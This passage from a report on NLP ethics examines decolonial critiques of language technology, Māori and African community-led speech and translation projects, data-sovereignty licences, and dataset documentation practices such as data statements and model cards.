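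He also asks researchers to respect *data sovereignty*, a people's right to govern how data about them or in their language are collected and used. He would judge a project by how much of the money went to Indigenous participants, what they thought of the result, and whether they could keep using it after the researchers left.

Perhaps his most practical proposal is to improve technology for the more widely spoken languages that people already use with outsiders. He develops this in his 2022 paper by distinguishing standardised, local and contact languages. A *standardised language*, such as Spanish, has fixed spelling, schools and a literature. A *local language* is small and mainly oral, and belongs to a particular area. A *contact language*, such as Aboriginal English or a creole, connects people in one area with the rest of the world. A language can move between these categories, as Zulu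 and Haitian Creole have done with institutional support.

NLP researchers often call any language with little training data "low-resource". That label groups Tamil, which has 75 million speakers and thousands of years of written texts, with Cree, which has 75,000 speakers and few written texts. More data and conventional software may be what Tamil speakers need, but many Cree speakers also speak English and may want something different for Cree.

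Bird illustrates the distinction with an emergency warning in French. Software can translate it into English. A bilingual person can then explain it in Aboriginal English, and others can pass it on in local languages. People replying to the authorities will probably use Aboriginal English too, so better speech recognition for that variety would help them.

Translating a message may not be enough. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Australian authorities told Aboriginal people in overcrowded houses to stand apart from one another. Yolŋu elders in Arnhem Land objected that officials had bypassed them by choosing one person to spread the news. They also objected that the advice protected individual bodies but neglected family and clan, which the Yolŋu idea of a body includes. Even a perfect translation would not have fixed either problem. The elders asked to work out the right message together. But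 Bird's approach depends on having an interpreter nearby, and a patient alone in a city hospital at night may have nobody to ask. Translation software for the patient's language could matter a great deal in that situation.

### Measuring coloniality across the field

Bird's evidence comes mostly from particular communities. Held, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP*, looked for similar patterns in about 58,000 NLP papers published up to September 2022. They worked out each author's country from email addresses and institutions. To find the languages studied, they searched the text for language names and used GPT-3.5 to discard passing mentions.

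In every decade, institutions in Western Europe and in countries that British settlers colonised, such as the United States and Australia, published more than 60% of the papers. Held and colleagues also compared stages of research. South America and Africa together had 16.4% of internet users, but their institutions produced about 2.7% of the papers at LREC, a conference devoted to language data, and 0.6% of the papers on new models and methods. None of the 97 papers about industrial or practical use came from either region.

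These figures show severe inequality, but they don't show that colonial history caused it. A European association runs LREC, which helps explain why 60.3% of its papers came from Europe, so some of the differences between stages reflect the choice of conference. China's share was about 3.5% at LREC but 29.4% among the modelling papers, which fits industrial investment better than a simple division between former colonisers and everyone else. Author location is a rough measure, since a Nigerian researcher at an American university counts as American, and 97 papers can't represent the products that companies sell.

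The study is more persuasive about how unequally researchers divide their attention among languages. Earlier work had measured linguistic diversity with *Shannon entropy*, *H* = −Σ*p* ln *p*, where *p* is each language's share of the mentions. *H* rises when researchers study more languages, even if one language remains dominant. Held and colleagues also calculated *equitability*, which is *H* divided by its maximum value, ln *S* for *S* languages.

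If English receives 70% of the mentions and three other languages receive 10% each, diversity (*H*) is 0.94 and equitability is 0.68. If English keeps its 70% and 15 other languages receive 2% each, *H* rises to 1.42 but equitability falls to 0.51. Similarly, diversity in NLP has increased, but equitability has not risen significantly since the first ACL proceedings.

Held and colleagues recommend methods that need less data and cheaper hardware, so that people with fewer resources can adapt the technology or build their own. More than half of the recent papers that mentioned graphics processors came from the United States and China. Researchers who do purely technical work can act on this recommendation, so it is easier to adopt than a call to change how the whole field thinks.

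### Speech recognition as language policy

Recent work applies the critique to decisions inside a system. In *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) argue that developers make language policy when they choose which varieties to support, how to spell them and which mistakes to count. For example, a voice service may list Spanish as supported but fail when a speaker uses Quechua words, or switch to English when it can't recognise what someone said.

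Their best example is the usual measure of speech recognition, *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Writing "a" for "the" in a ten-word sentence gives an error rate of 10%, and so does leaving out "not". In Yoruba, where tone distinguishes words, a transcript can have the right consonants and vowels but the wrong meaning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want speakers to judge whether the system has preserved meaning, respect and social distance, alongside the standard score. They don't test this in an experiment, but they set out an audit that others could run.

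They also discuss *productive non-recognition*, where people would rather a machine did not understand or record them, perhaps because of cultural rules or fear of surveillance. Higher accuracy would then make things worse for them. In *Plurification in/of language technology*, Koch and Giunchiglia (2026) likewise argue that adding examples from more cultures isn't enough, and that systems should allow for different ways of knowing. One system they recommend reduces dependence on English by linking languages through a shared store of concepts, but the Yolŋu idea of a body shows how hard it may be to find concepts that everyone shares.

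In *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, Bird (2025) goes far beyond his criticism of endangered-language projects. He claims that crises of ecology, meaning and language are merging and that large AI companies are accelerating them all, and he accuses language engineers of supplying talent to "plutocrats and kleptocrats". Data centres' growing electricity use supports part of the ecological complaint, but proving that AI accelerates language loss would require evidence that people are abandoning their languages faster because of it. His 2020 argument doesn't depend on these broader claims.

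### Objections

Many people want translation and speech recognition in their own languages, and a critic who calls such tools colonial may overrule them. Bird supports conventional technology for languages such as Irish and Zulu, whose speakers seek it. But for smaller languages, he quotes Roland Kuhn, who works on Indigenous language technology in Canada. Apart from the Inuit, no Indigenous community that Kuhn's team had spoken with showed much interest in machine translation between its ancestral language and English or French. Most preferred tools for learning and using the language. This supports Bird, but it comes from one team's conversations in one country. The Inuit exception makes sense because the government of Nunavut, a largely Inuit territory, does some of its work in Inuit languages.

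The objection is stronger when we count people instead of languages. Bird estimates that about 90% of languages are mainly oral and closely tied to a place. In the survey by Joshi and colleagues described earlier, the languages with almost no data made up a similar share of all languages but had only about 15% of speakers. The two groups aren't identical, but the comparison suggests that Bird's advice applies to most languages but a minority of people.

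In Quijano's theory, European culture attracts people because it offers access to power. A critic could therefore also dismiss a request for translation software as a product of coloniality, and then nothing speakers asked for could count against the critique. Bird avoids this problem by insisting that communities choose for themselves, so he must also accept their choice when they want the same tools as everyone else.

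Some of the critique also separates "Indigenous" from "Western" too sharply. Bird ends his 2020 paper by contrasting languages that their speakers treat as tools or data with languages that tend to be "untranslatable" and bound to a place. Yet his emergency example depends on people translating between the two, and he recognises that many Indigenous people use several languages every day. African American English fits neither group, although Held and colleagues trace its poor treatment to slavery and its aftermath. Mohamed and colleagues warn against dividing the world into "West and the rest", and Bird later conceded that even the term "local language" wrongly suggests neat boundaries. Researchers can more safely use the distinction as a reason to ask about a particular community than as a way to predict what its members will say.

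Asking the community is also difficult because its members may disagree. A grandmother might want certain stories kept off the internet while her grandson wants a chatbot that speaks the language. Bird grants that "No community speaks with a single voice" and warns that outsiders can unwittingly side with one clan or gatekeeper, but he doesn't explain who should decide when the disagreement persists. Cunningham and colleagues would have community evaluators settle disputes over transcripts and record their reasons, but somebody still has to choose the evaluators. These disagreements don't justify letting the researcher decide alone, but they do mean that naming a community partner isn't enough to prove a project has consent.

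Another objection is that talk of colonialism adds little to familiar requirements such as consent, ownership, privacy and fair pay. A contract can cover all of these, and many researchers will accept them more readily than an accusation of colonialism. But ordinary research consent usually comes from individuals, and one speaker may agree to record a story that belongs to a clan under local rules. The history of colonial rule helps explain why such groups want collective control, and why outsiders may still set the goal even under a generous contract. Once a project has collective consent and a goal the community chose, the word "colonial" probably adds little to the practical instructions.

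Held and colleagues take colonialism very seriously, but they too have doubts about the vocabulary. They avoid calling their own work "decolonial" because they think broad use of the word weakens Indigenous peoples' demands for the return of land.

The last objection is that good relationships take years, while many of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have only elderly speakers, who can't be recorded after they die. Bird recommends starting with a small pilot project that can grow as trust develops. He could also reply that rushing to build software won't help if the software doesn't keep languages alive. That reply is stronger for software than for recordings. If elders want to record something, a team could help them right away, leave the recordings under their control and postpone any decision about training models.

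### What would test the claims

Several of the disputed claims are about cause and effect or about what people want, and researchers could test them:

| Claim | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Language technology does little to keep languages alive | Introduce tools that communities want at different times in similar places, and measure for several years how often children use the language |
| Speakers of small languages prefer learning tools to translation | Survey people of different ages, including those who have moved away, after they have tried working versions of both |
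| Inequality in NLP follows colonial history as well as wealth | Compare countries with similar incomes, populations and research budgets but different colonial histories |
| Word error rate misses the mistakes that matter most | Have speakers rank several systems by the harm their errors would cause, and compare this with the ranking by error rate |
| Projects that begin with relationships last longer | Follow them alongside projects that begin with data collection, and record who still uses the results |

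Researchers would need to take particular care when comparing countries. If colonial rule made some countries poorer, comparing only countries with equal incomes would remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

No such study could settle whether a people has the right to refuse a technology. Bird bases that right on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognises their right to self-determination. A community could therefore refuse a tool that had worked well in every trial, just as a patient can refuse an effective treatment.

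## Does research done with language communities deliver what it promises?

Participatory research gives the people affected a say in its goals and methods. In NLP, its supporters hope it will produce better tools, leave speakers in control of their data and bring them the benefits. Some also expect it to revive languages or undo colonial patterns. Two of the best-known projects are run by Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, and Masakhane, a network of African researchers. Both have produced useful technology and given speakers more say over it, but neither has shown that people use their languages more as a result.

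### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media is a radio station in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five Māori tribes. It began in 1990, when few children were growing up with the Māori language. Hickey reports in *Numlock News* that 90% of Māori schoolchildren spoke the language in 1913, but only 12% of Māori did in 1985. The station broadcast interviews with elders mainly so that listeners could hear how they spoke. It eventually had thousands of hours of recordings, which staff found took too long to transcribe by hand (Te Hiku Media, 2022, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*).

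In 2018 Te Hiku Media launched a competition, described by The Spinoff, in which people used an app to record themselves speaking Māori. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had contributed 310 hours of speech, or roughly seven minutes each. Te Hiku Media attributes this response to the trust it had built as a broadcaster. A company without that history might have collected far less, even with a better app.

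The first speech recogniser was trained on about 400 hours of recordings. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the training data later grew to 5,000 hours and the word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. The team had also changed the model's design, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra data alone. Nine of the 11 people on the project were Indigenous.

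Leoni and colleagues also describe a case where speakers' control changed what the team released. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", though the spelling stays the same. A new version of the recogniser scored better overall but no longer handled this pronunciation. It transcribed "whakamua" (forward) as "haka mua", which makes no sense. The language specialists refused to release it. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had strengthened the link between the sound and the letter "h", and fixed the problem by adding 90 hours of varied Māori speech and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that mixed the two languages.

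The same version also confused "ko" and "kua", but either word could be grammatical in those sentences, and the specialists would have released it with that fault. An engineer looking only at the error rate would have had no reason to treat the two mistakes differently.

### A benchmark that outsiders can't use

Te Hiku Media also built its own benchmark because it thought the standard one, FLEURS, was poor. FLEURS tests speech in about a hundred languages, using sentences from Wikipedia articles translated into each language. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues marked the Māori portion as they would a student's work. They found beginners' grammar, misplaced accents and a translator who had described heavy traffic with "taumaha", a word for physical or emotional weight. There seemed to be only four speakers, two of whom had poor pronunciation.

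Their replacement, Te Taumata, contains 4,588 different sentences from 37 speakers, compared with 421 sentences in FLEURS. One part comes from four native speakers born before 1930, who learned Māori at home without much influence from English. The community wanted this sound most, so the team accepted slightly worse results on other kinds of speech to get better results on this one.

As the recogniser got better at transcribing the elders, it got worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues take this as further evidence that FLEURS is unsuitable, and the faults they found in it make that plausible. But the lower score could also mean that the recogniser got worse at formal, read speech, which some users need it to transcribe.

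Companies still advertise their results on FLEURS. ElevenLabs, an American voice-technology company, reports a word error rate of 3.1% for Māori in *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription*. That figure can't be compared with Te Hiku Media's 10% because the tests are different. Outsiders can't run the ElevenLabs system on Te Taumata because Te Hiku Media doesn't share the test freely. Restricting access has a scientific advantage because it prevents companies from training on the test, but it also means readers must take Te Hiku Media's word for its scores.

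### The dispute over Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser that anyone can download. OpenAI had trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori, as Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*. That is more than four times what Te Hiku Media's volunteers had recorded in ten days. The true amount of Māori may well be lower, because OpenAI used software to identify languages and found that most of the translation data labelled as Welsh was really English.

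In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), four members of Te Hiku Media's team objected to OpenAI's use of Indigenous data. They asked where OpenAI had got the data, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to build something from the data and release the result (quoted in Willison, 2023). In *Māori language governance & removal*, a Hugging Face user proposed retraining Whisper without Māori. Retraining would be expensive, and it wouldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded.

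OpenAI's defenders can point out that the audio was already on the public web and that Māori speakers can use the free recogniser too. Te Hiku Media answers that most Indigenous people lack the money and equipment to benefit from open tools, while companies can turn the same tools into products. The concern about commercial use is realistic, since foreign companies now offer Māori transcription, though this doesn't show that any particular company obtained its data improperly. The objection about consent doesn't depend on who profits, because speakers who agreed to a radio interview had not agreed to let their recordings be used to train a commercial system.

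Te Hiku Media has also gained from openness, building its first recogniser with free software from Mozilla and a later one with Nvidia's. Mozilla and Nvidia chose to release their software, whereas nobody asked Māori speakers about Whisper, so it isn't hypocritical for Te Hiku Media to use that software while restricting its own data and code. But the restriction still disadvantages other small language communities, which could learn a great deal from both. Papa Reo, the station's seven-year, state-funded project, is meant to help such communities build tools while keeping control of their own data, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

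### Guardians, not owners

Te Hiku Media set out its alternative in a *kaitiakitanga* (roughly, "guardianship") licence. The station regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and follows Māori customs when deciding on requests to use them. Any benefit should go back to the people who supplied the data and fund further work on the language, so speakers benefit as a group rather than through individual royalties.

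Te Hiku Media's terms differ between products. Under the licence for Rongo, a pronunciation app, recordings stay on the user's device unless the user chooses to share them. Developers who want to use Te Hiku Media's speech tools in their own software must sign a legally binding agreement. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that the agreement forbids them to use the tools for surveillance, to build collections of Māori text or speech, or to mine Māori data. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* leaves anything that developers process under the guardianship of whoever submitted it.

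However, a contract binds only the people who sign it, which excludes companies that copy audio from the web. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. Husband (2026) reports in *Digital Colonisation 2.0* that Māori experts were still asking for stronger protection in June 2026.

Guardianship also requires deciding who the guardian should be. *Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice that the researcher Te Taka Keegan decided not to release publicly. Keegan thinks the tribes of the woman whose voice it uses should control it, not the university, and is discussing this with three of them. A company has donated web hosting and computing for a year, but tribal control will be of little use if nobody can pay to keep the voice running after that.

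### Masakhane's volunteers

Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, began in 2019 with the problem that most of Africa's some 2,000 languages had no published translation system that other researchers could try to improve. Few African universities had groups working on the subject. Masakhane's founders decided to recruit anyone who wanted to help, with or without training in NLP.

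Wilhelmina Nekoto and colleagues (2020) describe how this worked in "Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation". The organisers wrote a computer notebook that trains a translation system step by step and runs in a web browser, using processors lent for free. A volunteer could choose a language, load a collection of translated sentences, run the notebook and publish the result. In online chats and weekly meetings, others helped with errors. Speakers, translators and engineers could contribute. In Namibia, one participant held sessions where Damara speakers collected and translated phrases about clothing, songs and prayers.

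The network produced benchmarks for more than 30 languages, and speakers judged the translations for about a third of them. This was a considerable achievement for volunteers, many of whom had never done research. However, most of the systems were trained on JW300, a collection of texts published by Jehovah's Witnesses. A system trained on religious magazines may do badly with a news report or a doctor's instructions. The publisher's terms also turned out to forbid data mining, so even researchers who carefully involved speakers had used text without its publisher's consent. The collection was no longer available for later work.

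Masakhane's later projects improved on this. Its members labelled the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, first in 10 African languages and then in 20. David Adelani and colleagues (2022) had translators produce news text for 16 languages, and showed that a few thousand well-translated sentences could greatly improve an existing model. The data helped researchers worldwide, including those at large companies, test systems on African languages.

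The network is no longer run only by volunteers. Its African Languages Hub funds new datasets and tools, and in 2025 Google's charitable arm promised the hub $3 million for work on about 40 languages. Such money can pay people who once worked for free. It also gives Google some influence over a project that began because large technology companies had neglected African languages, although a grant alone doesn't mean that Google sets the agenda.

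Masakhane's members control much of the work, but usually not who uses the results. They have published most of their models and data openly so that other Africans can build on them, but companies outside Africa can use them on the same terms.

### Principles and licences

The best-known attempt to reconcile data sharing with Indigenous control of data is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. CARE stands for *collective benefit*, *authority to control*, *responsibility* and *ethics*. Under the principles, Indigenous peoples should gain from data about them and decide how others use it. Researchers should explain how their work supports self-determination, and should put people's rights and wellbeing first throughout a project.

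The alliance offered CARE as a complement to FAIR, an earlier set of principles for making data findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data) and reusable. CARE focuses on the people behind the data. Researchers can follow both, because a public catalogue can describe recordings and explain how to request them without offering them for download. But CARE doesn't specify who should sign an agreement or what they should pay. Recent African licences are meant to fill that gap.

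Jenalea Rajab and colleagues, many of them at the South African company Lelapa AI, introduced the Esethu licence in 2025 with a collection of isiXhosa speech. Legal researchers at the University of Pretoria and Strathmore University in Kenya developed the Nwulite Obodo licence, whose Igbo name refers to building up a community. Both licences distinguish between users by location.

| Licence | Who can use the data or tools freely | What others must do | Where the return goes |
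|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Commons Attribution | Anyone who gives credit | Nothing more | No return required |
| Kaitiakitanga (speech tools) | Nobody automatically | Sign an agreement and respect Māori customs | The community and its language work |
| Esethu | African organisations | Pay for commercial use | Further data collection with local speakers |
| Nwulite Obodo | People in Africa and other developing countries | Agree on a benefit, which need not be money | The community that supplied the data |

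The African licences make economic sense, because local developers can experiment while richer users are expected to contribute. But location is a rough guide to need. A Nigerian student in London might face stricter terms than a wealthy company in Lagos, and a foreign company might try to qualify through a local branch. It is also too early to know whether many users will pay or simply choose other data.

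None of the three community licences meets the usual definition of "open", which forbids discrimination between users or purposes, so they conflict with what many researchers expect of a publication. When a conference asked about reproducibility, Duncan and colleagues argued that others could follow the process they had described, even though the benchmark, data and code were not public. Another community could use that process to build its own benchmark, but this would not let anyone check the reported error rates.

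As a compromise, reviewers could ask Te Hiku Media to run an outsider's recogniser on its benchmark and publish the score, or to let an independent examiner check its results under a confidentiality agreement. Scientists already do something similar with medical records. This would take staff time, which someone else should pay for because Te Hiku Media is a small radio station. It would also be slower than letting outsiders download the recordings, but many scientific claims could be checked without giving the recordings away.

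### Five years in one community

Steven Bird, whose earlier criticism of endangered-language projects appears in the previous section, has tried to show how researchers can work more closely with communities. In "Centering the Speech Community" (2024), Bird and Dean Yibarbuk, an Aboriginal elder, describe five years of work together in a remote community in northern Australia. They built simple prototypes to support what they were already doing, and learned from each other's different ideas about what technology was for.

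In "Must NLP be Extractive?", also from 2024, Bird argues for a "relational" approach to NLP in general. He counts about 500 languages with institutional support and some 6,500 that are mainly spoken. As in his earlier papers, he would keep translation and speech recognition mainly for the 500 and for contact languages. He describes projects that began with a plan to collect data and how Aboriginal people redirected them towards work that strengthened relationships.

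This evidence comes from participants in a few collaborations, so it can show that another way of working is possible but not how often it succeeds. That way of working would also be hard to extend to all 6,500 languages, because one researcher spending five years on each would add up to 32,500 years of work. Bird could reply that many communities don't want a researcher.

Te Hiku Media's work also complicates the division. Māori is an official language with its own schools and broadcasters, so speech recognition for it is acceptable under Bird's argument. But the station most wants to preserve the local speech that its elders learned at home. The same tool can serve both a language's institutions and its most local form if the people who build it know both.

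### What papers promise

*Beyond Good Intentions* (2026), by Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla, examines how other researchers describe such work. They chose 100 papers on multilingual NLP or languages with little data, starting with well-known ones, then following citations and searching the ACL Anthology. Two of the three researchers read mainly the abstracts and introductions. They labelled each paper's goal, its proposed means of reaching that goal and the evidence it offered, and agreed on more than 90% of the labels.

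Of the papers, 55% claimed to serve communities and 48% to reduce inequality. The team found that 42% relied on weak support, such as anecdotes, unsupported warnings, self-citations, or broad claims of benefit with little connection to what the researchers had built. It judged that 11% made unsupported claims about decolonisation or rescuing a language, and that 14% presented technology as a solution to social problems without showing how it would work.

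The team also found that 85% of the papers did have a plan, linking a definite technical contribution to a definite goal. A paper might say, for example, that a new dataset will improve translation for speakers of a certain language. But the papers often lacked evidence that speakers needed the translation or would benefit from it. To argue that their plans were feasible, 76 papers cited earlier NLP work and 28 offered opinions, while only nine cited research from other fields or opinion polls.

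Ousidhoum and colleagues compared ten of these papers with ten on English or Chinese that tackled the same tasks. The papers on languages with less data more often promised wide social benefits, including disaster relief and less ethnic tension, even when their main contribution was a benchmark. The team suggests asking whether anyone would make the same claim about a widely supported language and, if not, what justifies the difference. The difference is sometimes justified, because a language's first translation system can matter more to its users than another one for English.

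The sample was not random, and because the search terms included parts of the words "revival" and "decolonisation", it probably contains more ambitious claims than an average group of papers. Its percentages therefore can't be generalised to the whole field. The comparison of ten papers with ten others is too small to measure the difference precisely. Both annotators were authors of the study, and some papers may have qualified their claims in later sections. The team avoided naming individual papers in its criticism to protect junior researchers, which makes its judgements harder to check. The study's finding that researchers often promise more than they demonstrate is still convincing, because it fits Bird's complaint that technologists rarely measure whether anyone speaks a language more.

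### Why researchers might overclaim

Peer reviewers may encourage such promises. Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, studied review comments that treated a paper differently because of its language. One reviewer, for example, asked why a paper on Sanskrit was restricted to that language. That is a fair question for a paper that claims its method works for all languages, but not for one that claims only to study Sanskrit.

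The team had experts label 529 extracts from reviews, with at least three people reading each. It then tested six language models against these labels and used the most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to examine 15,645 reviews. The model flagged bias in 14.8% of reviews of papers about a single language other than English, compared with 0.4% for papers about English.

Those totals include unearned praise as well as unfair criticism. For criticism alone, the rates were 71 of 676 reviews (10.5%) and 43 of 12,125 (0.35%), still a thirtyfold difference. In the extracts labelled by experts, the most common unfair demand was for tests on other languages when the paper made no claim about them. Dataset and benchmark papers received more than three times as much biased criticism as model papers. This matters for participatory projects because their main product is often data.

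The exact rates depend on a model's judgement of a title, an abstract and a review. Reviewers also have fewer chances to comment on the language of a paper about English, since the paper may not name the language. The reviews came mostly from accepted papers, so if bias causes rejections, the study probably missed some of the worst cases. None of these limits seems large enough to explain the whole difference.

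Ousidhoum and colleagues suggest that pressure from reviewers may contribute to exaggerated claims. Authors who expect reviewers to call a language too small to matter have a reason to promise that their work will empower millions. Unearned praise could have the same effect, because some reviewers reward the choice of a neglected language without assessing the method. Neither study tests this explanation. Researchers could test it by comparing the introductions of papers before and after review, or by asking authors why they added their claims. If it is right, telling authors to be modest won't be enough while reviewers keep penalising modest papers.

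### The limits of taking part

Abeba Birhane, William Isaac and colleagues used both Masakhane and Māori data projects as case studies in "Power to the People?" (2022). They think participation can give people real influence, but warn that organisations can use it to make decisions look legitimate without giving up any control. A company might hold a workshop and then build what it had already planned. Participation also can't replace democratic government, because the people in the room may not represent everyone a system will affect.

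Te Hiku Media's language specialists could stop a release, and Masakhane's volunteers could choose their own languages and publish their own results. Other projects give participants less power and ask them only what they need. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 22 teachers in Hawaiʻi took part in four workshops to design tools for checking AI-generated material. They wanted to trace the "genealogy" of a source, the line of people who had passed the knowledge on, which is important in Hawaiian culture. An outside designer might well have offered an ordinary list of links. The study shows that consultation can improve a design, but it does not yet show that the tools help teachers or pupils.

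Taking part may also benefit volunteers' careers. Adelani was a doctoral student when he helped lead Masakhane's early projects and is now a professor at McGill University. But Ousidhoum and colleagues report that newcomers on papers with more than 15 authors almost never publish in the field again. They don't say how many newcomers on smaller papers return, and recent authors have had little time to publish again, so the finding doesn't show that large projects fail their volunteers. But it is a good reason for established researchers not to promise a career in exchange for unpaid work.

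### What speakers have gained

The evidence of benefit is strongest for the quality and availability of tools. Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser makes fewer errors on speech that matters to its community, and speakers had asked for captions and transcripts of the archive. Its Whare Kōrero app brings together broadcasts from all the tribal radio stations, while each station keeps control of its material. African researchers can now test translation in many languages that had no published benchmark in 2018.

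Kukutai describes a more direct benefit of data control, though not in language technology. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a Māori data platform gave tribes vaccination figures for small areas, which they used to decide where to send their outreach teams. But Kukutai doesn't report how many more people got vaccinated as a result.

Evidence about language use is much thinner. Duncan and colleagues estimate that about 71,000 people speak Māori very well and 190,000 can hold a conversation, and that the number is growing. But the revival began in the 1970s, long before the recogniser, and owes much to Māori-language nurseries and schools. Crediting software for that growth would require comparing people who use it with similar people who don't.

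Te Hiku Media may already have some of the data for a modest test. Rongo scores a learner's pronunciation and records progress, and learners can choose to share both. The station could compare early and late scores, then ask those who improved whether they now speak Māori more often at home. Keen learners would be more likely to use the app and share their data, so it would be better to offer Rongo to some classes a few months before others and compare the two groups. The station could run this study under its own licence, without releasing any recordings.

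## What should researchers document about their data and models?

The Māori part of the FLEURS test seems to contain just four voices, but someone who saw only a company's score on the test would have no reason to suspect this. Critics therefore ask researchers to publish descriptions of their data and models with their results, for both scientific and ethical reasons.

The scientific reason is that readers can't tell how far a result applies unless they know whose language the researchers studied. Under medicine's CONSORT guidelines, which date back to the 1990s, researchers report who was eligible for a clinical trial so that doctors can judge whether the result applies to their own patients. NLP researchers have often left out much more basic facts. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, cite surveys of two conferences, held in 2009 and 2015,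 in which 33% to 81% of papers didn't name the language studied, which always appeared to be English.

The ethical reason for documenting data is that people can't object to how a system uses their words, or to a system trained without data from people like them, unless they can find out about it. Bender and Friedman give the example of due process in the United States, where people whom the government deprives of liberty or property have a right to understand and challenge the decision. That is hard to do if software helped make the decision and its training data are secret.

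### A data statement, field by field

Bender and Friedman proposed that every dataset should come with a *data statement*, a structured account of whose language it contains, who labelled it and under what conditions. Papers that reuse the dataset would include a summary of 60 to 100 words and point to the full version. The full version has nine parts. Suppose the abusive-post project from the start of this report publishes 5,000 labelled posts:

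| Part | What it covers | Entry for the abusive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Which texts the team chose, and why | Replies to English football clubs that contain at least one of 40 insults, chosen to get plenty of abuse |
| Language variety | A standard language tag and a description | en-GB, informal British English; nobody checked for other varieties |
| Speaker demographic | Age, gender, ethnicity, first language, social class, number of speakers, any speech disorders | 1,900 accounts; the team did not contact the writers, so the rest is unknown |
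| Annotator demographic | The same personal details, plus relevant training | Four linguistics students in their twenties, all white and native speakers of British English |
| Speech situation | Time and place, spoken or written, spontaneous or edited, intended audience | Spontaneous public posts from August to December 2025, mostly meant for other fans |
| Text characteristics | Genre and topic | Short posts about football, many of them joking; 1,500 labelled abusive |
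| Recording quality | Equipment and background noise | Not applicable |
| Other | Anything else that matters | Two of the researchers, both football fans, wrote the list of insults |
| Provenance appendix | Statements for any older datasets included | None included |

Suppose a program trained on such posts catches 90% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 8% of the harmless ones. It correctly classifies 4,570 of the 5,000 posts in this dataset, or 91%, and 83% of the posts it flags are abusive. The moderator of an ordinary forum might conclude it is safe to delete whatever the program flags.

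The curation rationale shows why that would be a mistake. The team searched for insults, so 30% of the posts it collected are abusive. If only 1% of the forum's posts are abusive, the program will flag 45 abusive posts and 396 harmless ones out of 5,000, and about nine in ten deletions will be wrong. The search also missed any abuse that doesn't use one of the 40 insults, so the score doesn't measure how well the program detects such abuse. The annotators' details should also worry anyone whose users write African American English.

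Real datasets have similar quirks. Bender and Friedman wrote a data statement for about 19,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy had collected for research on hate speech. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian TV cooking contest, and only one of the 16 expert annotators was a native English speaker. A program could do well on this dataset partly by learning patterns specific to arguments about that show.

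Some of this information may be unavailable or too personal to publish. Bender and Friedman recommend stating what is unknown and giving ranges where exact details could identify someone, a real risk with only four annotators. *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024) presents a later version of the form, which adds sections on limitations, ethical review, distribution and maintenance.

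### Datasheets, model cards and ethics sheets

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a more general form in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). A *datasheet* can describe any data used in machine learning, including images and medical records. Its questions cover why the dataset exists, how its makers collected and cleaned it, what people should use it for and who will maintain it. It has less detail about language than a data statement does. The best time to write either form is while making the dataset, when the team still remembers its decisions and can change them.

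Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card* in 2019 as a document that developers release with a trained model. It describes the model's intended uses, the uses to avoid and its results for different groups of people, since an average score can hide differences between groups. The climate model cards described earlier adapt the idea to emissions.

Saif Mohammad proposed *ethics sheets* in 2021. Each sheet covers a whole task, such as recognising emotions, rather than a single dataset or model, so researchers can read it before they build anything. Mohammad's sheet for emotion recognition lists 50 considerations, including whether it is possible to tell what people feel from what they write or how they look. Developers write a model card after they have built the model, which is too late to raise that question.

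### What inspection has found

Many influential datasets came with little documentation, so other researchers had to examine them afterwards. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books used to train BERT. The dataset was supposed to contain 11,038 books, but they found only 7,185 unique ones. Romance novels were over-represented, and many books carried notices that forbade redistribution.

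Besides studying the web pages discarded from Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined what remained. The English version had 365 million documents. Its largest source was Google's patent site, where computers had translated some of the patents and scanned others from paper. For several tests of text generation, between 2% and 25% of the correct answers were in the corpus, so a model trained on C4 could score well by memorizing them.

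Dodge and colleagues estimate that Google's word list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in white-aligned English. In a sample of the removed documents, only 31% were mostly sexual. They used software to infer the dialects, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Google's description of the filter did not indicate this gap.

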